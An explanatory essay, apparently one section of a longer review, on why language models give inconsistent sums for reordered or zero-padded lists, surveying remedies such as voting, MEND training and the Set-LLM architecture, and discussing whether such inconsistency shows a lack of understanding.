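A short program can remove the zeros and sort the remaining numbers before the list reaches the model. The variants [67, 21, 58, 34] and [34, 0, 58, 0, 0, 21, 67, 0] both become [21, 34, 58, 67], so the model gets the same prompt each time. Any remaining disagreement comes from differences between runs of the same prompt.

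Accuracy now depends on a single version of the list. If the model wrongly answers 170 for [21, 34, 58, 67], it will answer 170 for every variant, including those it used to get right. Dropping zeros is more likely than sorting to raise accuracy, because the models in the 2024 experiment failed on padded sums at lengths where they could still add unpadded ones.

A program that can find and sort the numbers could also add them, so rewriting the input is more useful for tasks that a program can't finish by itself, such as choosing between answer options whose order shouldn't matter.

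### Voting over several orders

Another remedy is to ask for the sum with the list in several orders and take the most common answer. *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) analyses this idea for models that pick the best of several texts. If each order gives the right result more than half the time, and the errors are independent, the vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of orders. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time would reach 84% with five orders and 90% with nine.

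Voting can tolerate more errors on sums, because wrong totals often differ from each other. A right answer with 40% of the votes still wins if every wrong answer has fewer. But *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that the vote is right goes to zero as the number of votes grows.

Voting therefore helps only with errors that change with the order of the list. Of Mistral-7B-Instruct's 20 printed answers to padded sums of five ones, 13 were 6 and two were 5, so voting would give 6.

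Shared errors reduce the value of extra votes, just as related answers reduce the effective size of a sample. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses the same correction, dividing the number of votes, N, by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that figure above about 3.3. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy to lower the correlation didn't work in competition mathematics. Reordering a list may work better for errors that depend on position.

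Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off without changing the models' weights and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The overall harm was smaller than this suggests, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't help. None of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model beat a plain majority vote after statistical correction.

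Strong agreement doesn't show that a vote is safe either. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models on hard science questions, agreement among a few samples failed to identify the ones where voting would help.

Voting over a few random orders doesn't guarantee the same answer for every variant, since a different sample of orders may produce a different total. Voting over all orders does, given a fixed rule for ties, but it takes 24 calls for four numbers and more than 3.6 million for ten. A method that needs fewer calls is to drop the zeros, sort the list and then apply a fixed set of, say, nine shuffles, so that every variant leads to the same nine prompts.

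### Shorter steps and code

Splitting a long list gives the model easier sums. For example, twenty numbers can be split into four lists of five, and the model then adds the four subtotals. If it gets each of these five sums right 99% of the time, independently, it gets the total right 95% of the time (0.99⁵). Splitting raised accuracy in the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't ensure the same answer for every order, because reordering the list changes which numbers are grouped together.

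Code adds exactly, so the remaining risks are that the model skips the tool or miscopies something. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code occasionally did both. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) measured these risks for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model connected to an exact calculator. With four examples in the prompt, the model called the calculator in 81% of the cases that needed it. Training raised this to 99%. The trained model still wrote the wrong calculation for about 7% of word problems, but for less than 2% of expressions embedded in ordinary text, which are closer to a bare list. Larger models probably use tools more reliably.

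Mohsenvand also proves that if every calculation is exact, a wrong final answer must come from the inputs passed to the calculator or from how the results are combined. For a sum done in one call, the error must therefore occur in copying the list into the code or copying the total into the answer. Software can check both steps by comparing the numbers in the code with those in the prompt, and the model's answer with the program's output.

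### Training on reordered and padded versions

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) developed a training method called MEND in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*. They start with a problem that gives some values and the rules for combining them, one fact per line. They shuffle the lines, add irrelevant facts, and pair each new version with the original answer. Then they fine-tune the model on all the versions.

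The models were trained on arithmetic problems that take two or three steps and tested on problems that take one to four. The table shows average accuracy with the facts in the order the solution needs them, in random order and in reverse. In the voting method, a model paraphrases the question eight times and takes the most common answer.

| Model | Order of facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Voting over eight paraphrases | MEND |
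|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Solution order | 77.6% | 64.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Random | 43.8% | 62.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reversed | 37.8% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Solution order | 74.1% | 62.1% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Random | 42.4% | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Reversed | 26.9% | 60.6% | 71.4% |

MEND almost closed the gap between orders. Voting helped with reversed facts but lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points when the facts were already in a convenient order, possibly because the paraphrases disturbed that order. Yao and colleagues also trained on several valid orders of the solution steps while keeping the question fixed. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy on reversed facts to 32.9%, so the benefit seems to come from varying the question.

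With MEND, the smaller model's accuracy on four-step problems in solution order fell from 23.0% to 11.5%. Yao and colleagues didn't report how often the models gave the same answer to different versions of the same problem.

MEND also helped with irrelevant facts. It still did best on test questions with up to 40 of them, although the training questions had at most four. This result is only weak evidence about zero padding, since a model can add a zero without changing the sum.

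Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small 2019 model, from scratch on sums of six numbers modulo 7, 11 or 13. The reordering test used lists from the training data, but in different orders. The model needed 10,000 to 20,000 training examples to get more than 99% of these right. For numbers modulo 13, that is less than 1% of the nearly three million ordered lists without zeros. Zero padding took only about 1,000 examples.

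They also invented an operation that gives each collection of numbers a random result, which stays the same when the numbers are reordered or padded with a zero. Nobody can calculate this result from the numbers, yet the model learned to handle reordering and padding as well for this operation as it did for addition. It had apparently learned to recognise a list from training and repeat its answer. Every list in the test had appeared in training in some order, so the test doesn't show that the model could add.

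### An architecture that ignores order

Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, change an existing open model so that its output cannot depend on the order of the elements in a marked part of the prompt. An ordinary model gets information about order from the position number of each token and from the causal mask, a rule that lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The conversion takes four steps:

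1. Remove the position numbers.
2. Remove the causal mask within the prompt, so that every prompt token can draw on every other. The model now ignores all order, including the order of words and of the digits in a number.
3. Put position numbers back, but start every element of the list at the same position. Suppose the list {12, 3} starts at position 6 and each digit is a token. The 1 and the 3 are then both at position 6, and the 2 is at position 7. The text after the list continues at position 9, as it would normally.
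4. Block attention between different elements of the list. Without this step, the model can't distinguish {12, 3} from {32, 1}, because both have a 1 and a 3 at position 6 and a 2 at position 7. Their sums are 15 and 33. With the block, the 2 can draw on the 1 in the first list and on the 3 in the second.

The proof follows the tokens through one attention layer. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token, A the attention weights and W the matrix that the layer applies to the tokens, so that the output is AXW. Each token keeps its position number when the list is reordered, so its row moves without changing. If P is the matrix that moves the rows, the new input is PX. The mask depends only on which tokens share an element, so the attention weights move in the same way and become PAPᵀ. The new output is:

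(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW)

This works because PᵀP is the identity, so the layer produces the same rows as before in a different order, and so does every later layer. To produce an answer, the model takes a weighted average of the rows. This average doesn't depend on their order, so the next-token probabilities must be the same.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can still cause small differences. Egressy and Stühmer ran their tests at 32-bit precision and saw no inconsistencies.

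They tested five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% over all orders of the options but got only 23.7% of the questions right in every order. With the new architecture, both figures were 57.8%. The new architecture needed one run per question, whereas a vote over all orders of four options needs 24. Fine-tuning took between one and four hours on a single GPU.

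Egressy and Stühmer didn't test sums, and their guarantee doesn't cover padding. An added zero shifts the position of the text after the list and takes a share of the attention. Blocking attention between elements also prevents the numbers from combining directly, so the model has to add them at the tokens of the surrounding text. This might make long sums harder.

### Exact addition inside a model

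A model that adds exactly needs no separate fix for order or padding. Two papers from late 2026 describe small models with exact addition of two numbers built in.

In Mohsenvand's system, a program gives Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time, as two digits and a carry, and the model outputs the digit to write and the next carry. Each input digit can be blank or 0 to 9, and the carry can be 0 or 1, so there are 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 possible inputs. The model receives nothing else, so if it handles all 242 correctly, it can add numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and confirmed that the model passes every case.

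The system solved all 220 problems in a comparison that included sums of up to 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other models, solved 217. The guarantee depends on hiding the earlier steps from the model. Mohsenvand proves that if a model can also read those steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on a longer problem.

To add a list, the program would have to feed each total into the next addition. Ordinary software therefore carries out much of the procedure, and the model supplies the column sums. A version trained for conversation also lost 5.8 percentage points on GSM8K word problems.

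In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent write addition into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The agent added components that read the digits of each column, work out the carry and produce the next digit of an immediate answer. All ten attempts produced models that got every test sum right, on 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. Before the tests, the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits.

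These additions work only for one wording of the question and were tested only on pairs of numbers of equal length. They can also fail when five to eight neighbouring columns each sum to 9. Random tests rarely check this, since 3,000 random sums contain on average fewer than one run of five such columns. Swapping the two numbers may not reveal the fault either, because the column sums stay the same.

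### Testing a model after a remedy

Some remedies make the invariance test uninformative. If a program sorts the list and drops the zeros before prompting the model, every version of the list produces the same prompt, and the test measures only the variation between runs. The proof of Set-LLM's order invariance holds for any weights, so even a copy with random weights would give the same answer for every order of a list.

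Training on reordered, reversed or padded lists doesn't force the answers to agree, but it makes agreement on those kinds of change less informative. A tester can use lists that didn't appear in the training data in any order, and changes that the training left out, such as adding pairs of numbers that cancel. If developers rewrite the list or change the architecture to force agreement, the tester has to run the invariance test on the original model and judge the modified system by its accuracy.

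## What inconsistent answers show about a grasp of addition

Suppose a model answers 180 for [34, 58, 21, 67] and 170 for the same list reversed. It is tempting to conclude that the model doesn't understand addition. The argument starts like this:

1. Reordering a list, or adding zeros to it, doesn't change its sum.
2. A system that computes addition therefore gives the same answer to every version of a list.
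3. This model gives different answers to two versions.
4. So on these inputs, the model isn't computing addition.

The argument is valid if "computing addition" means giving the true sum for every input in question. If it means following a method for adding, step 2 is false, because a system can follow a sound method and still make mistakes. On the first meaning, it is certain that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but nothing follows about other lists.

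To conclude from inconsistent answers that a model hasn't grasped addition, we have to assume that a system that has grasped it always gets such sums right. Few people would accept that about themselves. A weaker assumption is that such a system may make random slips, but no more often in one order than in the other. We would need repeated runs, rather than a single pair of answers, to show that a model slips more often in one order.

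### Invariance as a mark of understanding

Yan and colleagues supply the missing premise by definition. They define a rule as an algorithm that applies consistently to all valid inputs, and a true grasp of it as maintaining performance and obeying properties such as commutativity even in unfamiliar conditions. Their formal criterion is the weaker premise, since it requires only that a model be about equally likely to give the right sum for A + B and B + A. A model clearly fails this criterion on pairs where it got one order right and the other wrong in all ten runs.

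Their best evidence that models lack a general method of addition comes from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy on them from 83.0% to 97.2%, but its accuracy on sums with letters in place of digits fell from 0.6% to zero. A model that had learned a general method might be expected to apply some of it to letters, although letters add difficulties of their own.

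Another of their tests is less convincing. They argue that accuracy should never rise as numbers get longer, and that a drop followed by a rebound is a sign of separate tricks for separate lengths. But their accuracies for Qwen2.5 7B fall from 95.1% at four digits to 79.2% at nine, then stay near 79% up to 13 digits. The only clear rebound is from 51.5% at 19 digits to 57.7% at 20. Uneven accuracy can also come from how a tokenizer splits numbers of different lengths, which has little to do with whether the model knows the rule for addition.

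Imani and Palangi claim, in the other direction, that a model that preserves the group properties of addition probably understands the operation well. Even if that is true, violating those properties shows a lack of understanding only if understanding requires consistency, as it does under Yan and colleagues' definition.

### Knowing the rule and slipping

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020) applies it to machine learning in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. For example, English speakers easily understand "The dog who bit the cat barked", but they stumble when a sentence nests several such clauses inside one another. They know the grammar, but the longer sentence overloads their memory.

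To avoid excusing every failure this way, Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor motor control probably explains the dropping. But a chimpanzee called Nim didn't master language even when researchers replaced speech with signing, which made it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the ability itself.

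Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. The first helps little where people already do better than the machine. To apply the other two to sums, a tester can make people answer quickly and without paper, or let a model write out its steps and use a format that suits it.

Changes to the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. GPT-4 got most shuffled word problems wrong, but got them all right when asked to reason. Claude Sonnet 5 could count more than four times as many letters when they were separated by commas as when they were separated by section signs. Knowing how to count doesn't depend on punctuation, so the second result looks like a limit on performance.

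The small models that Yan and colleagues tested are harder to defend in this way. The prompts already told them to think step by step, yet swapping the numbers still changed many results. Having a model write out the running total at each step didn't improve its accuracy. Models did worse when given rules and worked examples. By another model's grading, Qwen2.5 7B handled carries correctly 74% of the time without them and between 38% and 55% of the time with them.

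Training a model to reason at length helped. Llama 3.1 8B handled carries correctly in 0.25% of the sums written in letters, while a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 35%. This doesn't settle whether the original model already knew how to carry, because training can teach a model something new as well as help it use what it knows.

### People and the order of numbers

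People's sums depend on order too. In *Number order in addition affects cognitive effort*, Khatin-Zadeh, Farsani and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people pairs of two-digit numbers to add in their heads, with 12 seconds for each sum. Every pair appeared in both orders, mixed in with unrelated questions.

| | Larger number first (37 + 15) | Smaller number first (15 + 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 281 of 450 (62%) | 221 of 450 (49%) |
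| Average time for a correct answer | 6.4 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The study is small, and its statistics don't quite match. Based on the counts, the odds of a correct answer were 1.7 times as high with the larger number first, but the paper's regression gives a ratio of 1.3, which is only just statistically significant. Some answers may also have been counted as failures because they came too late.

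A much larger dataset supports the direction of the effect, though not its size. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected more than 90,000 arithmetic problems from 513 users of an app. People answered one-digit sums about 55 milliseconds faster when the larger number came first. By the paper's formula, a sum like 7 + 4 takes about 2.7 seconds, so the difference is around 2%.

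Order matters more when people have to estimate. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which students quickly estimated a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse. The correct answer is 40,320. In *Temporal momentum*, people who added two durations gave longer totals when the shorter one came first (an average of 914 milliseconds, compared with 857 when the longer one came first).

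These results cast doubt on even the weaker premise. Adults who know that 15 + 37 equals 37 + 15 still seem to get one order right more often than the other, so an effect of order doesn't by itself show that the rule is missing.

The comparison has limits, though. The people in the addition study had 12 seconds and no paper, while the models Yan and colleagues tested could write out their steps. A person who saw both sums side by side would also notice that the answers had to match, and would correct a mismatch. Tests of language models usually put the two versions in separate prompts, so the model can't compare them.

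### Understanding that exists only on tests

A third reading starts from what a test can show. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

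Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on an example x, and f(x) the verdict of the person or model being tested. A set of examples S is a keystone if any human whose verdicts match f* on all of S must also match it everywhere else. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it matches f* on all of S but not everywhere else. Keystones are therefore reliable tests for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

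Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 correctly defined 94% of 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged just over a quarter of the examples of it and failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit one.

The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate prompt which of the two it had produced. This test resembles comparing a model's sums for two versions of a list. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

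None of these concepts was addition, but the same idea applies to it. A student who can explain why order doesn't matter, and who adds 20-digit numbers correctly, will probably get the right sum in either order, apart from occasional slips. We need to test whether this is also true of a language model, whether or not we would call inconsistent answers a lack of understanding.

The definition is too strict because it leaves no room for slips. An adult who explains addition correctly and then gets a timed sum wrong would also fail to match f* everywhere. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that their tasks aren't too hard for people and that the models made mistakes no one who understood the concept would make. They support this with examples, which are weaker evidence than human scores on the same questions would be.

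### Consistent answers without understanding

Agreement between answers is poor evidence of understanding when the answers are wrong. For some padded sums of five ones, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave 6 every time. A program that sorts the list can also make any model look consistent. Imani and Palangi's procedure avoids the first problem because it requires answers to be correct as well as consistent.

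Training can also make a model's mistakes more uniform. Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, fine-tuned two models to solve word problems by writing short programs. They then changed the numbers in the problems, which changed the answers but not the method. The number of problems that Llama 3.1 8B got right in the original but wrong in some variant fell from 431 to 212, and the number it got wrong in the original but right in some variant fell from 167 to 87.

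Zhou and colleagues overstate this when they call it "consistency without correctness". Llama's accuracy rose by about five percentage points on both the originals and the variants, so part of the extra consistency came from getting more problems right. The gap between the two barely changed, at roughly 14 points. The researchers did find cases in which the trained model repeated the same mistake across every variant, so consistency can be a sign that a model has settled on the wrong method.

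Even correct and consistent answers can come before understanding. In *Fostering Formal Commutativity Knowledge with Approximate Arithmetic*, Hansen, Haider and colleagues (2015) gave schoolchildren timed sums. Some repeated the previous sum with the numbers swapped, so children who copied the earlier answer could finish more. In a separate task, the children had to mark the sums that needed no calculation. Practice at estimating led them to use the shortcut more but had no comparable effect on their ability to pick out those sums. Hansen and colleagues conclude that children can use commutativity correctly before they understand why it works.

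### The same answer from different internal states

A model can give the same answer for every order of a list without representing all the orders alike. An ordinary adding program, for example, goes through different running totals for different orders and still reaches the same sum.

Tao's experiment with shuffled function rules suggests that better models may even distinguish the orders more clearly. For each of the 16 models, Tao averaged the internal states over the prompt, grouped them by the order of the rules, and calculated at each layer:

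separation = (spread between the averages for different orders) / (spread among problems in the same order)

Both spreads are mean squared distances. A high value means that changing the order has a large effect on the model's internal states compared with the differences between problems.

Models with higher separation tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in the three settings. After Tao controlled for model size, the correlation remained statistically significant in the two settings with two-step problems, but with three-step problems it fell to 0.47 and was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

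This doesn't show that representing order makes a model more accurate. Keeping track of each rule's position may help in this task because the model has to find the right rule in a list, but a sum includes every number regardless of its position. Tao also notes that the measure may pick up superficial information about position.

People show a roughly similar inconsistency. In *Repeating Numbers Reduces Results*, Fischer and Shaki (2018) asked adults to show the result of a sum by pointing to a place on a line. People pointed further left, where the smaller numbers are, for sums like 13 + 13 than for sums like 11 + 15, although most of them would presumably have said 26 for both. In a second experiment, people adjusted a line's length to match the result, and they made it shorter when the two numbers were the same.

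Testers should not treat different internal states as a failure of invariance. Identical states also do not show that a model can add, since an architecture that ignores order produces them for reordered lists even with random weights.

### Results that would tell the readings apart

Some of the disagreement is about the word "grasp". But the readings also predict different results, and a tester can check those.

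| Reading | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has no general method for adding | The same sums fail in run after run, even with reasoning and a convenient format, and training on some kinds of sum doesn't help with others |
| The model can add but slips | Errors become more common as the task gets harder, and mostly disappear when the model can reason or check its work |
| The model can state the rule but not use it | It explains that order doesn't matter, yet gives two different totals for reordered lists in the same prompt, even with time to reason |
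| The model gives consistent answers without adding | It gives the same wrong total for every version, or does well only on lists that it saw in training in some order |

Two simple experiments would help. In the first, the tester puts both versions of a list in one prompt, asks for both sums, and compares the answers with those from separate prompts. If the two answers now agree and are usually right, the model can use the rule to correct itself, but if they agree and are usually wrong, it may only have copied its first total. In the second, adapted from Hansen and colleagues' marking task, the tester gives the model the true sum of one list and asks which of several other lists must have the same sum. Some should be reordered or padded versions of the first list, and others should differ from it by a single digit.

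Different readings can also be true of different models, or of the same model on different lists. The small models from 2024 still made errors when prompted to work step by step, which favours the first reading, at least for long numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on long series of additions and subtractions when it could reason first. That fits the second reading better, although the test didn't reorder the amounts.

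### Arithmetic slips and advanced mathematics

In 2020, Firestone mentioned machines that could solve college-level mathematics problems but failed on 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Yan and colleagues suggest that success on hard benchmarks may hide a superficial grasp of basic rules. That may be true of the models they tested, but arithmetic errors alone don't show that a model's grasp is superficial.

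Differences in working conditions can explain part of the contrast. On a hard problem, a model can usually write out its reasoning and may notice a mistake as it does so. A model that has to give a sum immediately has no written steps in which to notice a missed carry. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer than half of Greenblatt's short arithmetic problems right. This explanation doesn't apply to the models that Yan and colleagues told to think step by step, though.

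A reasoning model that is good at one kind of problem isn't necessarily good at another. Yan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The reasoning model got fewer ordinary sums right (74.8% against 83.0%) but more of the sums written in letters (6.9% against 0.6%). The researchers suggest that some reasoning models may overthink simple problems.

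A model's record in advanced mathematics therefore doesn't show that it will give the same total for a long list whatever the order of the numbers. Yan and colleagues give dose calculation as an example of a task where a wrong sum could do harm, and there the total still needs to be checked, however good the model's record.
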